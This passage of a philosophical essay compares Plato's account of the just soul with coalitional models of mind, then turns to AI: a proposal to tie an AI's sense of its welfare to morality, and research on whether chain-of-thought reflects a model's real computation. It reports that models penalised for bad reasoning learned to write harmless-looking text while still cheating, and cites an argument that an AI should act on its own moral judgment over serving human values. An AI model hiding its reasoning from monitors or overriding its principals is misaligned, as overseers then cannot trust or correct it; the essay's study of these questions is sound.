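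Some scholars think knowledge supplies the link. Plato's philosophers study the forms, which are perfect and unchanging, such as beauty itself, and try to imitate their order. Perhaps they also want to create more order in the world, which would include helping other people. But Plato says in eight places, by the survey's count, that the philosophers will have to be compelled to rule, so knowledge doesn't seem to make them eager to help. This reply would also give no motive to people who aren't philosophers.

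Brown, who wrote the survey, prefers to explain the link between a just soul and just behavior through early education, as he did in a 2004 article. Children in Plato's city grow up with stories and music that teach them to love what is fine and hate what is shameful, long before they can understand why. If nobody can have a just soul without such an upbringing, and the upbringing also makes people behave justly, then everyone with a just soul will behave justly. The wording of the commonplace tests supports Brown, because Socrates asks about a man whose "birth and breeding" match the just city, not about everyone with an orderly soul.

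This is probably the best account of what Plato assumed, but anyone who accepts it concedes a good deal to Sachs. The upbringing explains both the inner order and the honesty, so someone who acquired an orderly soul in another way, for instance among well-disciplined pirates, might have the order without the honesty.

Penner instead replies that Plato never changed the subject. He compares justice to epilepsy, which Greeks before Hippocrates called the Sacred Disease and some blamed on spirits. Parents who sent for help wanted it for whatever the disease really was, even if it was a disorder of the brain. In the same way, Thrasymachus means to talk about whatever justice really is, even if it turns out to be a state of the soul he has never considered. Penner accepts that this state is self-interested and very different from what most people mean by justice. He also accepts that Plato must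 give readers at least a preliminary case for thinking that justice could be something so surprising.

Penner is right that people can disagree about the nature of one thing while describing it in different ways. But his example relies on a causal link that Plato's case is missing. Doctors can identify the Sacred Disease with a brain disorder because the disorder causes the seizures that everyone was already talking about. When people talked about justice, they were already talking about conduct, such as stealing and keeping promises. Plato would therefore have to show that order in the soul produces good conduct and disorder produces bad conduct, which is much the same link that Sachs said was missing.

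### What happens to a part with bad aims?

The choice of ruler matters most when one part of the mind wants something bad. In Plato's just soul, reason can recognise that a desire is bad for the whole and keep it from growing. The danger is that a passion can take reason's place, as it does in the tyrannical man, and make the rest of the soul work for it.

Minsky's society of mind has no permanent ruler that a bad part could replace. A destructive agency like Wrecker competes with all the others for control, and a censor may block it if it has caused trouble before. But the trouble has to be something the child notices, such as a broken toy or a scolding. If the child started wrecking other children's towers and nobody objected, nothing in the theory would restrain Wrecker more than any other agency. Minsky traces children's ideals largely to their parents, so he relies on upbringing nearly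 as much as Plato does.

Coalitions depend on their members' consent, whether through vetoes or the markets and votes that Ngo suggests. This protects weak members from a tyrant, but it also protects bad members. Suppose an employee notices a colleague's mistake, and the employee's mind consists of an ambitious subagent and a spiteful one, each with a veto.

| What the employee does | Ambitious subagent's score | Spiteful subagent's score |
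|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Quietly helps the colleague | 1 | −2 |
| Exposes the mistake at a meeting | 2 | 3 |

If the employee would otherwise say nothing, the spiteful subagent vetoes helping, and both subagents agree to the exposure. Neither has exploited the other, and no deal could make either better off. Only the colleague, who has no vote, loses.

A third subagent that cared about the colleague could veto the exposure, but it could also bargain its veto away, for example by allowing one exposure in return for help on several other occasions. Consent therefore protects outsiders only if some member cares about them, and only as far as that member's bargaining power allows. Strengthening the kind member may not be a simple remedy, since Lee and colleagues showed that, under certain conditions, a hostile component has to grow along with a friendly one.

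### The contented embezzler

Sachs's objection to Plato applies equally to some people's hope that a mind will treat others well if its parts agree or have struck a fair bargain. Agreement among the parts may make a mind more effective and more content, but we need a further argument to show that it makes the mind kind or honest.

Suppose a guardian spends ten years stealing an orphan's inheritance. Unlike Plato's oligarchic man, he feels no inner conflict about it. His reason plans each transfer, his spirit is proud of his skill, and his appetite is content to wait for the money. He keeps his other promises because a good reputation protects the scheme. He is wronging the child even though his preferences are consistent and every part of him is satisfied.

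Plato would say that reason doesn't really rule this man, because it only serves his appetite for money and doesn't know what is good for him. That may be true, but this reply defends the claim that ordered minds are good by making good aims part of what "ordered" means. Someone who knew only that the guardian's parts agreed with each other still couldn't conclude that the orphan was safe.

In a similar case in Book I, Plato has Socrates ask Thrasymachus whether a band of thieves could accomplish anything if its members wronged one another, and Thrasymachus admits that it couldn't. Plato concludes that successful criminals must have some justice among themselves, and that completely unjust people couldn't act together at all. He then says that injustice has the same effect within one person, setting him at odds with himself.

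The argument gives some reason to think that a thoroughly chaotic mind can't do much deliberate harm. But it also implies that good order can make harm easier, since thieves who share fairly can steal more. In a note on the passage, Paul Shorey cites John Locke's view that robbers keep faith with each other only as a rule of convenience within their own group. The parts of the guardian's soul could treat each other fairly for the same reason.

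Plato might also predict that the guardian's greed will grow until it wrecks his plans. This probably happens to some embezzlers. But it is a claim about how greed usually develops, and a guardian with moderate tastes and a good accountant could keep stealing from the orphan in his care without ruining himself.

Supporters of coalitional models face the same difficulty. One compares such minds to the Persian and Roman empires, which often let the peoples they absorbed keep their own religions and customs. He argues that evolution favours those who cooperate over those who seek power, so a superintelligent AI wouldn't be disastrous by default. A reader replied that the empires were lenient "if you surrendered!" The supporter concedes that a superintelligent coalition might care no more about human values than people care about ants' values.

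### Why should an AI be moral?

A philosopher writing for AI safety researchers has applied Plato's answer to AI. He worries that a system with good values might give them up as it became more intelligent. It would know that its developers had trained those values into it and had interests of their own. It could then ask, like Thrasymachus, whether morality was only something the powerful had taught it for their benefit.

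Most people have selfish reasons to behave well, because others punish them if they don't. A very powerful AI, like a tyrant or the man with the ring, might have no such reason. Developers could train it to accept morality without asking why, but it might notice that this disposition also served the developers. When the philosopher asked Anthropic's Claude 4.6 to justify its values, the model endorsed them but mentioned a "docility problem". If training had made it inclined to accept the results of training, its endorsement would be less independent than it seemed.

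He proposes that developers tie an AI's assessment of its own welfare to morality, so that it would judge itself to be doing well only if it acted morally. This requires only that AI systems judge what would be good for them, not that they have any real welfare. Such an AI would not have to choose between its own interest and other people's. He argues that it would also have a reason to keep its values after learning where they came from, because it would be glad to have them. He admits that other sets of values might be just as stable but hostile to people, so he wants developers to choose an AI's values before the AI does.

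One commenter replied that a well-designed AI wouldn't need such a reason. If asked why it cared about kindness or about people not suffering, it could say that it just did. The philosopher answered that this works only for a system without conflicting desires. Someone with a hundred dollars left might want both to give it to charity for moral reasons and to spend it on dinner for selfish ones, and would need some way to decide. He thinks AI systems that learn by imitating people may have the same kinds of conflict.

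Another commenter pointed out that developers can reward behaviour but don't know how to make a model value something for a particular reason. The philosopher suggested training on documents about AIs whose well-being depends on being moral. Experiments by Kutasov and colleagues give this some support, because training on advice that included reasons carried over to new situations unusually well. But the advice gave reasons for acting ethically, and the researchers didn't try to persuade a model that ethics was good for it.

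The most serious reply is that an AI that is good at philosophy might stop believing what its developers had taught it about its welfare and work out for itself what was good for it, and nobody knows what it would conclude. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* raises a similar problem, arguing that a competent AI should have its own moral uncertainty and act on it instead of blindly serving human values.

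Plato starts with inner order and, as Sachs objects, has to show that it leads to good conduct. The philosopher's proposal avoids this problem because it would make good conduct part of the AI's idea of its own welfare from the beginning. But then the AI's treatment of people depends on what it has learned to call moral, and harmony between its interests and its morals doesn't protect people if those morals are wrong. An AI trained to find its welfare in conquest could be just as harmonious and as glad of its values.

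A commenter on *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* suggests dividing the work among different AI systems. Some could do philosophical research without any sense of themselves as agents affected by the results, while others made plans on behalf of people and institutions. This would separate two jobs that Plato gives to reason, knowing what is good and directing action. The planning systems would then take their aims from outside, which Plato thought was second best for a person.

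## Can inner structure be read from outward conduct?

To decide which part of a mind should rule, one has to know what parts it has. Nobody can observe the parts of a soul directly, so Plato looks at a city, which is larger and easier to see. People who study language models have a similar shortcut. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and the text often reads like an argument among several people. These shortcuts work only if the city has the same structure as the soul, and the written reasoning has the same structure as the model's inner workings.

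### Why trust the large letters?

Socrates' comparison with large and small letters depends on a condition, "if they are the same" (Paul Shorey's translation). If the letters differ, reading the large ones doesn't help, and a reader who can't make out the small ones can't easily tell whether they match. Williams thought that Plato simply assumed a match, which would make the argument circular. Yu replies, following Blössner, that Socrates only proposes the likeness as a hypothesis and means to test it.

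Socrates expects a man and a city to have the same structure partly because people call both of them just. A shared word is a reason to look for a common structure, but it is poor evidence that there is one. People also call both a woman and her diet healthy, but the diet has no organs to be in good order and is healthy because it keeps her well.

If the soul has three parts with the same jobs as the city's three classes, then whatever makes a city just might well make a soul just too. But Plato uses the city to find the soul's structure, so he can't assume that structure to justify the comparison. Socrates seems to notice this, and he goes on to ask whether the soul really has these three parts. The city suggested the division to him, but he argues for it using examples from individual souls, those of the thirsty man and Leontius.

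Socrates also says that a city gets its qualities from its citizens. If a Thracian city is spirited because of its people, an observer can infer that many Thracians are spirited. But Plato needs a different conclusion, that spirit is a separate part of each Thracian, and this does not follow. An effect can also be organised quite differently from its causes. For example, three judges who are each consistent can together produce an inconsistent verdict.

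Plato's own safeguard is Socrates' promise to return to the city if its account of justice fails for the individual (434d–435a). This is sensible, but someone who keeps adjusting two accounts until they agree will reach agreement even if both are wrong. The check is useful only if the evidence about the individual is independent of the city. In the Perseids text, Socrates tells Glaucon that their present methods will never settle the matter exactly, and that there is "another longer and harder way".

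### A debate on the page

A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained, mostly by rewarding correct answers, to write a long stretch of working before it answers. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. Anyone can read it, whereas the activations that produce it are billions of numbers, so the text can seem like Plato's large letters, a more readable version of what is inside the model.

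Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, make the most detailed case that the text reasoning models write has a social structure. They gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary models trained to follow instructions. Another language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then checked the responses for questions that the text goes on to answer, changes of perspective, conflicts between perspectives, and reconciliations.

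The reasoning models did much more of this, even after Kim and colleagues adjusted for the models' longer outputs. Compared with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model of the same size, DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely to ask and answer its own questions and 21 points more likely to change perspective. QwQ-32B differed even more from its ordinary counterpart. It was also 29 points more likely to set perspectives against each other; Kim and colleagues list no such increase for DeepSeek-R1. Most of these behaviours were more common on harder problems.

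The judge also divided each text among the voices it seemed to contain and filled in a short personality questionnaire for each voice. One task was to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire". The judge found seven voices in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. One was an outgoing stylist who kept suggesting new versions, and another was an anxious, disagreeable checker who objected when a version added a word that "wasn't in the original". DeepSeek-V3's reasoning on the same kind of task seemed to have only one voice.

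Kim and colleagues tested the judge's accuracy on transcripts of 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. It was good at estimating how many people had spoken. It assigned 82 percent of the words to the right speaker in debates with two speakers, 76 percent with three and 69 percent with four.

But every debate had between two and eight speakers, so the test shows that the judge can tell several people apart, not that it would find only one voice in the notebook of a mathematician who argues with herself. That case matters most here, since a single network writes every word of a chain of thought. A better test would add diaries, soliloquies and working notes by single authors and count how often the judge found more than one voice.

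### Turning up "Oh!"

Kim and colleagues supplemented their reading by changing a model's activations, as the maze researchers did to steer a virtual mouse. The model they changed was much smaller, with 8 billion weights, and developers had trained it to imitate DeepSeek-R1.

Kim and colleagues analysed the model with a sparse autoencoder, a program that describes a network's activations as a combination of a few features from a list of 32,768. They used another language model to judge how often the text samples that activated each feature were conversations. From the features whose samples were mostly conversations and which tended to be active near the start of a sentence, they picked number 30939. It is active on words like "Oh!", and about 66 percent of its samples were conversations.

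They then tested the model on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The model solved 27.1 percent of 1,024 such puzzles. Adding the feature to its activations at a strength of 10 raised its accuracy to 54.8 percent, and subtracting the feature at the same strength lowered it to 23.8 percent. With the feature added, the model also wrote more questions to itself, changed perspective more often, and checked its results about six more times per puzzle.

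The feature affects how well the model does, but it is less clear that conversation is the reason. When Kim and colleagues picked conversational features at random, accuracy was only about 4 points higher than with random features of other kinds. Most of the gain seems to come from something particular to feature 30939, which they chose partly because earlier research linked surprise to changes of perspective.

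A simpler explanation, which doesn't require several agents inside the model, is that "Oh!" made it try again. If each attempt at a puzzle had a 27 percent chance of success, and attempts were independent, at least one of two would succeed about 47 percent of the time, and at least one of three about 61 percent. The model's 54.8 percent lies between these. Real attempts aren't independent, but Countdown suits retrying because the player can tell at once whether an answer is right.

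The training experiments are better evidence that a conversational format helps. When Kim and colleagues rewarded a small model for correct answers and a tidy format, its output came to include more self-questioning and more expressions of conflict, though they had rewarded neither. In another experiment, before training by reward, they trained some models on dialogues and others on monologues about the same problems, with the same correct answers. After 40 steps of training by reward, one model solved about 38 percent of the puzzles if it had started with dialogues and 28 percent if it had started with monologues. For a second small model, the figures after 150 steps were 40 and 18 percent.

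This is good evidence that practice at writing dialogue can help a model learn to solve puzzles, but it doesn't show that the speakers in the dialogue correspond to anything in the network. Kim and colleagues define a society of thought as text that simulates an exchange among perspectives, and they decline to say whether it is the discourse of a simulated group or one mind's simulation of such a discourse. If it is one mind's simulation, the model is more like a playwright writing several characters than like Plato's soul, which has distinct parts.

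### Taking the words away

If the conversation mattered, removing its most obvious signs should make the model perform worse. Wang, Feng and colleagues had already tested this in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!* (2025), using QwQ-32B, one of Kim and colleagues' two reasoning models. They stopped it from writing "wait", "but", "oh", "hmm", "alternatively" and a dozen similar words, and gave it problems from American mathematics contests.

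| Contest | Usual accuracy | Accuracy without the words | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 91.25% | 95.50% | −30% |
| AIME 2024 | 73.33% | 71.33% | −16% |
| AIME 2025 | 66.67% | 68.00% | −31% |

Accuracy hardly changed, and the model wrote much less. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports a similar result on another set of mathematics problems.

These results suggest that much of what makes the text sound like a conversation is dispensable, but they don't refute Kim and colleagues. In an example from another model that Wang and colleagues examined closely, the reasoning still contained some checking, but only where it was useful. A debate can also go on without the word "but". A strong model that already checks its work too often may gain from checking less, while a weak one gains from checking more.

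*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) raises a related doubt about the features. The researchers collected features that were more active on reasoning than on ordinary text, then inserted a few words strongly associated with each feature into ordinary text. Depending on the model and the texts, 45 to 90 percent of the features responded, although the text still contained no reasoning. For a sample of 248 of the remaining features, a language model wrote two kinds of counterexample: text without reasoning that activated the feature, and paraphrases of real reasoning that didn't. None of the 248 passed this test as a reasoning feature.

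One of the models Ma and colleagues studied was the small one that Kim and colleagues steered, though they looked at a different layer. They weren't replying to Kim and colleagues, who describe feature 30939 only as a marker of surprise. In either study, a feature can reliably accompany an activity because it detects the words people use while doing it. Ma and colleagues add that reasoning might be spread over many features, which their method would miss.

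*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) suggests that this caution was justified. The study looked for features of longer stretches of text instead of single words, and tested them on passages where the writer abandons one approach and returns to an earlier point. After the researchers removed the telltale words, these features still recognised 66 percent of the passages, while two word-by-word methods recognised fewer than 5 percent. So a model's activations can contain information about a change of course itself, as well as about the word "wait".

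### How much of the computation is on the page?

A chain of thought could be a report of what a model's network is doing. It could also be a tool, like the carried digit someone writes down when adding a column of figures. In the Countdown example, a model that has written "30 − 25 + 3 = 8" can read the 8 back and look for a way to get from 8 to 32. The written 8 then helps cause the answer, whether or not the text describes how the network found it.

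A good deal of evidence suggests that a model's written reasoning is an unreliable report of how it reaches its answers. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that models often reached correct answers to school arithmetic problems through invalid steps, especially on the harder problems. Nobody was monitoring the models or pressing them to make the text look good. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes several stranger results. In one, researchers replaced a model's correct working with irrelevant or incorrect text, and its performance on a formal task didn't suffer. In another, rows of dots worked in place of readable reasoning. In a third, between 30 and 60 percent of the written steps had very little effect on the answers to mathematics questions.

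Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist whose laboratory produced the first of these results, compares the text to mumbling to oneself to jog one's memory, where the particular words may hardly matter. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees, saying that the company's model solved a famous mathematical problem by reasoning as a person would. He also dismisses some critical results from Apple as a quirk of now-obsolete models. The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed on both sides accept that findings about small open models may not hold for the best current ones.

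A model's written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model can't do the task without it. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* cites evidence that models find it hard to hide what they are doing from a monitor on tasks that require written reasoning. It also cites work that sets a limit on how much step-by-step computation a standard language model can do without writing it down. But *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) explains that some models reason in lists of numbers that they never turn into words.

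Training can also strengthen or weaken the connection between a model's written reasoning and its computation. Models penalised for bad reasoning have learned to write harmless-looking text while still cheating. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), by contrast, describes a method that encourages a model to write text containing as much information as possible about its output. This made the model's behaviour easier to predict from its reasoning. A match between text and computation in one model is therefore weak evidence of a match in another.

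If every written number in a Countdown solution fed into the next step, as the text implied, that would show that the model used its working, but not that there were several speakers. A single process could have written both "Oh, that's too small" and the attempt before it. The same behaviour fits many divisions into parts, as Lee and colleagues' theorem shows for probabilities.

The programmer Drew McDermott warned against this kind of mistake in a 1976 passage quoted by Quanta Magazine. A researcher who names part of a program "UNDERSTAND" may persuade himself that it understands. McDermott advised calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone was still convinced. His objection applies to Socrates' argument from the shared word "just" and to the word "society". Kim and colleagues' feature can be called by its number, 30939, and described as a pattern that makes a small model write "Oh!",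 check its sums more often and solve more puzzles.

### From one model to all intelligence

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), two of whom worked on the society of thought, draw a much larger conclusion from it in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They argue that intelligence has always been social, and they expect it to grow "like a city" rather than into one enormous AI mind. They note that primates' intelligence increased with the size of their groups, and that language and writing let people build on knowledge that no individual could hold. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep grain accounts without understanding the economy they helped to run.

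These are reasonable points about groups. But the scribe and his colleagues were separate people who could know different things, while the voices in a chain of thought come from one set of weights and can all draw on the same text. Evans and colleagues rely on the earlier study by Kim and colleagues to extend their argument from the Sumerians to DeepSeek-R1, and they state its findings more strongly than Kim and colleagues do. They write that conversational structure "causally accounts for the models' accuracy advantage". Kim and colleagues, discussing the same results, say that the social structure "might not be epiphenomenal", meaning that it may be more than a by-product.

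Even when the participants really are separate, researchers disagree about whether discussion is what helps. In a common method, several copies of a language model propose answers, criticise each other's and revise their own. *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?* (2026) notes that recent work has questioned whether this interaction produces the improvement. Having several answers can help by itself. If three copies are each right 60 percent of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority of them will be right about 65 percent of the time without any discussion.

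### Taking the weights apart

Researchers can look for a network's parts in its weights instead of inferring them from its output. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) did this for a small language model with about 67 million weights. Their method splits each of the model's main tables of weights into many simple pieces that add up to the original. Each piece responds to one pattern in the activations and adds one pattern to the table's output.

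Any table of numbers can be split in endless ways, so the method needs a way to choose among them. Braun and colleagues train a second network to predict which pieces the model needs for each word of input. They then switch off some or all of the other pieces, wholly or partly, and check that the model's predictions stay much the same. They choose some of these combinations at random and others to do as much damage as possible.

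The combinations matter because two pieces can cancel each other's effects. Suppose one piece raises the score of a word by 5 and another lowers it by 5. A careless tester who switched off both would see no change and conclude that neither was needed. But switching off either one alone changes the score by 5, so both count as needed under this method.

The method found about 10,000 pieces that the model used, with about 205 needed on average at each position in a text. Many have functions that are easy to describe. One responds to the word "it", another to words like "and" and "or", and another to forms of the verb "to be". Many also cut across the units that engineers had built into the model. When Braun and colleagues gave the method two or four times as much room, it didn't find more pieces in use, which is some evidence that the number reflects the model and not only the method. They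 also changed how the model predicted emoticons by rewriting part of it.

This method is much closer to Socrates' longer and harder way than reading a chain of thought is, but it still needs a lot of work. When the researchers kept only the pieces that the method marked as needed, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after roughly a tenth of its training. A thorough enough search could still find pieces marked as unneeded whose removal wrecked the output. The model is also tiny and isn't a reasoning model, so nobody has yet used the method to look for the voices that Kim and colleagues describe.

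The pieces the method has found so far look more like Minsky's agents than Plato's citizens. A piece that responds to the word "it" has no goals and can't form an alliance. If a reasoning model contains parts with goals, they would presumably be large groups of such pieces, and Braun and colleagues have only begun to group the pieces.

A researcher could combine the two approaches in a modern version of Plato's check. She would look for a group of components that the model needs to produce the disagreeable checker's voice in the sentence-rewriting task. She would then switch that group off and give the model new problems in chemistry and arithmetic. If the objections disappeared everywhere but the model kept producing new ideas, there would be good reason to think the checker was a part of the model. If the model lost both abilities, or kept objecting in a different tone, the checker would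 probably be only a feature of the text and not a separate part of the model.
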